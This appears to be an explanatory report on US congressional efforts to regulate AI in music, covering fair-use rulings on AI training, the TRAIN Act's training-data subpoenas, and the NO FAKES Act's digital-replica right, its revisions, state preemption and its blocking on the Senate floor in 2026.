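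Alsup and Chhabria agreed, to musicians' disadvantage, that the fees a developer would have paid for a training license do not count as market harm. Chhabria considered the argument for counting them circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law required one. The Copyright Office disagreed, saying that unlicensed training should be harder to defend where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. Deals between labels and music generators have since made such a market easier to show.

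On September 29, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled that the AI developer ROSS Intelligence did not make fair use of Westlaw's summaries of court decisions when it trained a competing legal search tool on them. The tool's potential to replace Westlaw mattered in that dispute, but the ruling has limited value for songwriters. ROSS's tool pointed lawyers to existing court opinions and did not write new text, and the judges distinguished it from generative AI, The Rio Times reported. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, but not those in Massachusetts and New York, where the record labels' main cases against Suno and Udio are.

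Sag's flat "no" has not proved to be an accurate description of the law, but it has been closer to the results in the generative AI cases. A music generator may be the best test of market dilution, since its output reaches the same listeners, on the same services, as the recordings it was trained on.

### A right to see the training data

Ortiz and Harleston both told the subcommittee that copyright owners can't enforce their rights until they know what a developer copied. Blackburn took up this problem in July 2025 by sponsoring the TRAIN Act with Peter Welch, Adam Schiff and Josh Hawley. Copyright owners have no reliable way to find out whether an AI company used their work, and no law requires the company to tell them, according to *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025), from Welch's office.

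Under the bill, a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained a model on their work could ask a federal district court for a subpoena. The developer would have to hand over copies of the training material or records that identify it, according to Digital Policy Alert. Noncommercial users of a model would be exempt. The House version also covers people who assemble datasets for others and limits each request to works the owner controls, PPC Land reported. If the developer ignored the subpoena, a court would presume that it had copied the works, PYMNTS reported.

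That presumption would help a songwriter prove copying, the first step in a lawsuit, but it wouldn't establish infringement. Anthropic and Meta didn't deny copying books. They won on fair use, which the TRAIN Act doesn't address. The bill doesn't require payment either. According to GovInfo, the Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and a House companion went to the House Judiciary Committee in January 2026.

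Blackburn went much further in March 2026 with a discussion draft of a broad federal AI law, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would declare that copying protected works without authorization to train AI is not fair use. In effect, Congress would answer the question she had asked Sag. A songwriter suing a developer could then defeat a fair use defense without evidence of market harm, even if the AI's output did not compete with anyone's work.

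### The case against her bills

Defenders of fair use can object that the TRAIN Act might expose a developer to thousands of subpoenas, each requiring a search through trillions of words. Copyright arises automatically, so almost anyone who has posted photographs or essays online could plausibly believe that a model had learned from them. Rivals could also use subpoenas to probe trade secrets. These are better reasons to draft the bill carefully, with fees or a standard search procedure, than to reject it. Brooks himself told Coons that artists could already search Stable Diffusion's dataset by name or web address.

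The objections to abolishing the defense are more serious. Sag told the subcommittee that AI did not require "a major overhaul" of copyright, and that overly strict laws would drive development abroad. He noted that Japan and the European Union already had exceptions for copying works for computer analysis. Depending on how Congress defined AI, a blanket rule could also cover plagiarism detectors and academic research, which courts have had good reason to treat more leniently than a song generator. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that backed Warhol's side in 2022, has argued that mandatory licensing would leave AI development to companies that could afford the licenses.

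Brooks doubted that AI's recent advances would have been possible without fair use. Rao's testimony is evidence against that claim. He said Adobe had trained its Firefly image generator on its stock photo library and had made up for the smaller dataset with more engineering. But Bloomberg reported in 2024 that some of those stock images had come from other companies' AI generators, so Firefly was less independent of unlicensed training than it sounded. Harleston had a stronger argument when he told Hirono that licensed music services take in millions of songs a week. Music has relatively few large owners and detailed ownership records, which makes licensing far more practical for songs than for the whole web.

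The White House rejected Blackburn's approach in its legislative framework, also published in March 2026. It took the view that training on copyrighted material does not break the law and recommended that Congress leave the dispute to the courts.

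## The April 2024 hearing on AI copies of voices and faces

In October 2023, before the third hearing, Blackburn, Coons, Klobuchar and Tillis released a discussion draft of the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal right against unauthorized digital replicas. Blackburn called it "a good first step in protecting our creative community" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2023).

The draft gave this right to everyone, famous or not. Coons told the hearing that state publicity laws often focus on celebrities and leave ordinary people without a remedy, according to Iyer's *Transcript* (2024). Anyone who produced an unauthorized replica would be liable, but a platform that hosted or distributed one would be liable only if it knew that the person depicted hadn't agreed. Tillis called the draft "a strict liability bill," meaning that defendants could lose without knowing they were doing anything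 wrong. By Coons's account, that was true of people who made replicas but not of platforms.

The draft exempted news, parody, satire, criticism, and documentary or biographical works. The right lasted for the person's life and 70 years after death, as copyright generally does, and heirs could use it to block or license replicas. Tillis also questioned a rule that required people to hire a lawyer before licensing their own likeness.

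### Three questions for Warner's chief executive

Six witnesses testified on April 30, 2024. In the first round, Blackburn put all three of her questions to Robert Kyncl, the chief executive of Warner Music Group, who had spent 12 years at YouTube. The recording used for Iyer's transcript cuts out during Blackburn's opening remarks. The official record is the U.S. Senate's *The NO FAKES Act* (2024), printed as Senate Hearing 118-581.

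Blackburn first asked why Congress needed to act. Apparently addressing Kyncl, she said he had told her before the hearing that the country had got data privacy wrong, and she added that it must not get AI wrong too. Kyncl answered that "as Sen. Blackburn said, we got it wrong." Nobody tested the comparison, because the two were quoting each other. Kyncl also argued that open-source AI models would speed up the spread of fakes, so Congress had to pass a law that year. This is a fair reason for urgency, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

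Blackburn then said some commentators thought existing privacy and property law was enough to get fakes taken down, and asked Kyncl why it wasn't. He compared the problem to spam email, saying that fakes would arrive in such volume that no individual could deal with them and that the existing framework amounted to "whack-a-mole."

Kyncl explained why enforcement is hard, but he didn't identify a gap in the law. Even with a new federal right, singers could still have to chase fakes one at a time unless platforms searched for copies automatically. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, had already given a better example of a gap. While union members were voting on a contract in 2023, someone circulated a fake video of him urging them to reject it. The video wasn't selling anything, so a publicity law limited to commercial uses wouldn't have helped. He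 could perhaps have sued for defamation, but he didn't know who had made the video, and a lawsuit would have come too late for the vote.

Finally, Blackburn asked whether platforms should be responsible for unauthorized fakes "that they're continuing to allow to be distributed." Kyncl wanted to develop conditions for platforms to meet and hold them liable if they failed, but he said there should first be "an opportunity for them to cooperate." This was more cautious than the answer she invited, perhaps because Warner depends on the platforms for its income. It was also the most useful of his three answers, since platforms can follow a rule against ignoring complaints much more easily than one that requires them to recognize every fake.

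### FKA twigs and control of a voice

Kyncl had brought one of Warner's artists, the British singer Tahliah Barnett, who performs as FKA twigs. She testified that she had built an AI version of herself that could speak in her tone of voice, and had tried it in French, Korean and Japanese. She planned to use it to talk to fans about her album and handle routine promotion, which would leave her more time to make music. It mattered to her that she could grant or refuse consent.

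FKA twigs had also found songs online that she never made, including fake collaborations with other artists. She said someone could change her lyrics or message, pair her with a musician she didn't want to work with, or spoil the surprise of a real collaboration. Blackburn had described this kind of harm in her 2023 interviews without naming a musician who had suffered it, and twigs supplied a real case, though she did not say how much money she had lost. Kyncl argued that fakes cost artists income because streaming services divide a fixed pool of revenue, so a fake twigs song takes money from the real ones. His reasoning is sound for any fake that earns royalties, but he gave no figures either.

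Her testimony also raised the question of whether an artist needs protection from her own label, which Blackburn didn't ask Kyncl. Kyncl told Tillis that artists should be able to transfer the new right outright. Crabtree-Ireland feared that a 21-year-old might sign it away for 50 years, and he suggested a limit of about seven years. Lisa Ramsey, a law professor at the University of San Diego, preferred one to five years and separate consent for each use. Graham Davies, who represented streaming services as head of the Digital Media Association, said the right should stay with the person for life. Those who wanted limits on transfers had the better case, because a new artist has little bargaining power, and a right that she must give up to get a record deal doesn't give her much control.

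### Free speech and the streaming services

Ramsey thought the draft violated the First Amendment because it was vague and covered too much lawful speech. The government can punish fraud, but the draft also restricted replicas that misled nobody. She proposed separate rules for three harms: deceptive impersonation, sexually explicit fakes, and replicas that replace a performance the person would otherwise have given. A disclaimer might prevent the first, for example, but it wouldn't help the victim of a sexually explicit fake. She believed a revised bill could survive in court.

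Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, cited *Forrest Gump*, in which Tom Hanks's character talks with Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon. The studio did not need consent from the presidents' heirs, and Sheffner said requiring it would let heirs censor portrayals they disliked. Publicity laws had mostly covered advertising and merchandise, while this bill would reach films and songs. He wanted Congress to protect only living performers, and only from replicas that replaced their performances. He also urged senators to check whether laws on fraud, defamation and false endorsement already covered the harm.

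Davies objected to the burden on streaming services. He said that they come last in the distribution chain, and that only the person who made a recording and the label that delivered it know whether the singer agreed. He wanted liability to fall on whoever first released a fake, and he said that services were already removing fakes quickly.

Blackburn's second question addressed Sheffner's point about existing law, and Kyncl only partly answered it. Her third was about Davies's subject, and Kyncl conceded part of Davies's case in a conditional reply. She asked nothing about free speech, the most serious objection that day and the one that later stopped the bill.

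### How the bill changed

The four senators introduced the bill on July 31, 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Senators Introduce NO FAKES Act to Create a Universal Right* (2024) reported. It expired when that Congress ended, and they reintroduced it in April 2025. By then Republicans controlled the Senate, and Blackburn chaired the subcommittee on privacy and technology. On May 21, 2025, she held a hearing that largely focused on getting the bill passed, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). The witnesses included Martina McBride, the country singer whose Spotify complaint Blackburn had cited in 2023, and a YouTube executive who supported the bill. On May 20, 2026, the sponsors released a revised text, which Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) counted as the fourth version.

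| | October 2023 draft | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| People and companies | Liable for producing an unauthorized replica | Liable for distributing one, or for offering a product or service primarily designed to make them |
| Platforms | Liable if they know the person did not consent | Liable if they know, with a procedure for notifying them |
| Takedown | No procedure | Removal after a valid notice |
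| Appeal by the uploader | None | Counter-notice |
| Licenses during life | Required a lawyer or a union contract | Written and specific, for no more than 10 years |
| State laws | Left in place | Overrides future laws but spares older ones |

In 2024 the sponsors added the takedown procedure, which met much of Ramsey's concern about platforms. She had testified that a service should be liable only if it knew about a specific fake, and she again advised against strict liability in Ramsey (2024), *Answers to Questions from Senator Tillis for Lisa Ramsey*. She had also asked for a counter-notice, so that someone whose parody was removed could get it back, but the sponsors didn't add one until 2026.

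The new text also addresses Kyncl's complaint about whack-a-mole. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "digital fingerprint" as a label computed from a file that lets a service recognize other copies of it. A singer who reports a fake song once shouldn't have to report every identical upload. But fingerprints work less well on new songs, which a cloning tool can make in minutes, than on copies of the same file.

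The labels mostly lost on contracts. The bill would let people license the right during their lifetime but not sell it, according to IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). Its 10-year limit on licenses, described in *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026) by the Free Speech Coalition, an adult entertainment trade group, is longer than Crabtree-Ireland or Ramsey wanted. The sponsors kept a right after death, which Sheffner had opposed, but since 2024 the bill has required heirs to renew it to keep it for the full 70 years.

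These changes won over some former critics. The Motion Picture Association now endorses the bill, as do YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). OpenAI's support makes sense because the bill regulates replicas, not training. Kyncl had told Hirono that AI companies should need consent to train on a person's voice and should keep records of what they used. The sponsors left both demands out of the bill, but Blackburn pursued the records through the TRAIN Act.

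Excessive removal is still a risk. A platform that makes no good-faith effort to take down fakes could owe up to $750,000 per work, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), while deleting a lawful parody costs it almost nothing. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a tech industry group, said this would push platforms to remove too much and called the counter-notice system "unworkable." Her first criticism is convincing because even a good appeal process restores a joke only after it has been offline for a while, and many people won't bother to appeal.

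### State laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Blackburn had suggested a "federally preemptive" publicity law to Harleston in July 2023, but the draft she released three months later left state laws in place. Sheffner told the April 2024 hearing that the draft contained "essentially a no preemption provision," and he, Davies and Ramsey all wanted the federal law to override conflicting state laws. The bill introduced in July 2024 adopted much of their view. Blackburn's office said it would "largely preempt" state laws on digital replicas.

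Tennessee had already passed its own law by then. Governor Bill Lee signed the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security) in March 2024, and it took effect that July. The act covers simulations of a voice as well as real recordings. It also lets people sue companies that distribute software whose main purpose is to make unauthorized copies. Record labels can sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract, and Roll Call reported that the federal bill would also allow this.

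In May 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. At her hearing that month, Blackburn cited Tennessee's protections and said there should be no moratorium until Congress had passed a preemptive law. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to pass a version that put states' federal funding at risk. He said it would not affect laws such as Tennessee's, according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won’t Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). Critics' concerns extended beyond music, and the Texas Tribune (2025) quoted an advocacy group that wanted states to be free to respond to new problems over the next ten years.

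At the end of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium that exempted some laws, including those protecting a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. This weakened Cruz's assurance, because an AI company could have argued in court that the ELVIS Act's rule on cloning software imposed such a burden.

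Blackburn withdrew from the deal within about a day. She said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. She argued that Congress shouldn't stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own protections. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Tillis, her partner on the NO FAKES Act, cast the only vote to keep it.

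Blackburn's positions in 2023 and 2025 are compatible. She would let Congress override state laws if it replaced them with a federal protection, and the moratorium offered musicians no such protection. Her brief deal with Cruz fits this principle less well, since it would have restricted the states for five years and offered only exceptions in return.

The 2026 bill reflects the same compromise. It would override future state laws on digital replicas but preserve legal claims that existed on January 2, 2025. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) gave the ELVIS Act as an example of a law whose claims would be preserved, so Tennessee singers could keep their state claims and gain a federal one. The cutoff date was probably chosen because new replica laws took effect in California and Illinois one day earlier.

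Blackburn told the Judiciary Committee in June 2026 that "America needs one set of rules for AI." Her bill wouldn't provide that for replicas, because a national music service would still face the older state laws along with the federal one. Bos also objected that the bill fails to deliver the uniform standard its sponsors promised. The objection is reasonable, but full preemption could have taken away protections Tennessee's artists already had, and Blackburn would have struggled to defend that at home.

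### Approval in committee and defeat on the floor

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18, 2026. Blackburn's office called the vote unanimous, but Roll Call reported that Cruz, Padilla, Mike Lee of Utah and Eric Schmitt of Missouri all raised concerns, mostly about free speech. Padilla also thought the duties of streaming services and video game developers needed more work.

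Blackburn was meanwhile negotiating with the White House over a larger legislative package. It would have overridden some state AI laws and included the NO FAKES Act, age verification and the Kids Online Safety Act, her bill on children's use of social media. Cruz told Trump in an Oval Office meeting that the package could not realistically pass the Senate, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

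On September 30 she tried to pass the NO FAKES Act on its own by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Cruz did. He asked whether the bill might cover the AI images that Trump shares or satire from *The Onion*. Blackburn replied that it posed no threat to free speech and targeted scams that would be illegal offline. Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is."

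Cruz's examples were weaker than his general point. The bill exempts parody and satire, so *The Onion* would have a good defense if sued. But a platform that receives a complaint has to decide quickly whether a realistic fake is satire, and the bill gives it a financial reason to decide that it isn't. Blackburn's answer about scams did not address this, since the dispute is over replicas that deceive nobody, and Ramsey had agreed in 2024 that Congress could ban fraudulent ones.

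The bill's last formal step was its placement on the Senate calendar on June 24, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The House Judiciary Committee had not acted on the companion bill when Cogent Strategies, a lobbying firm, published *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Cogent suggested attaching the measure to a year-end bill that Congress has to pass, as lawmakers did with three intellectual property bills in December 2020.
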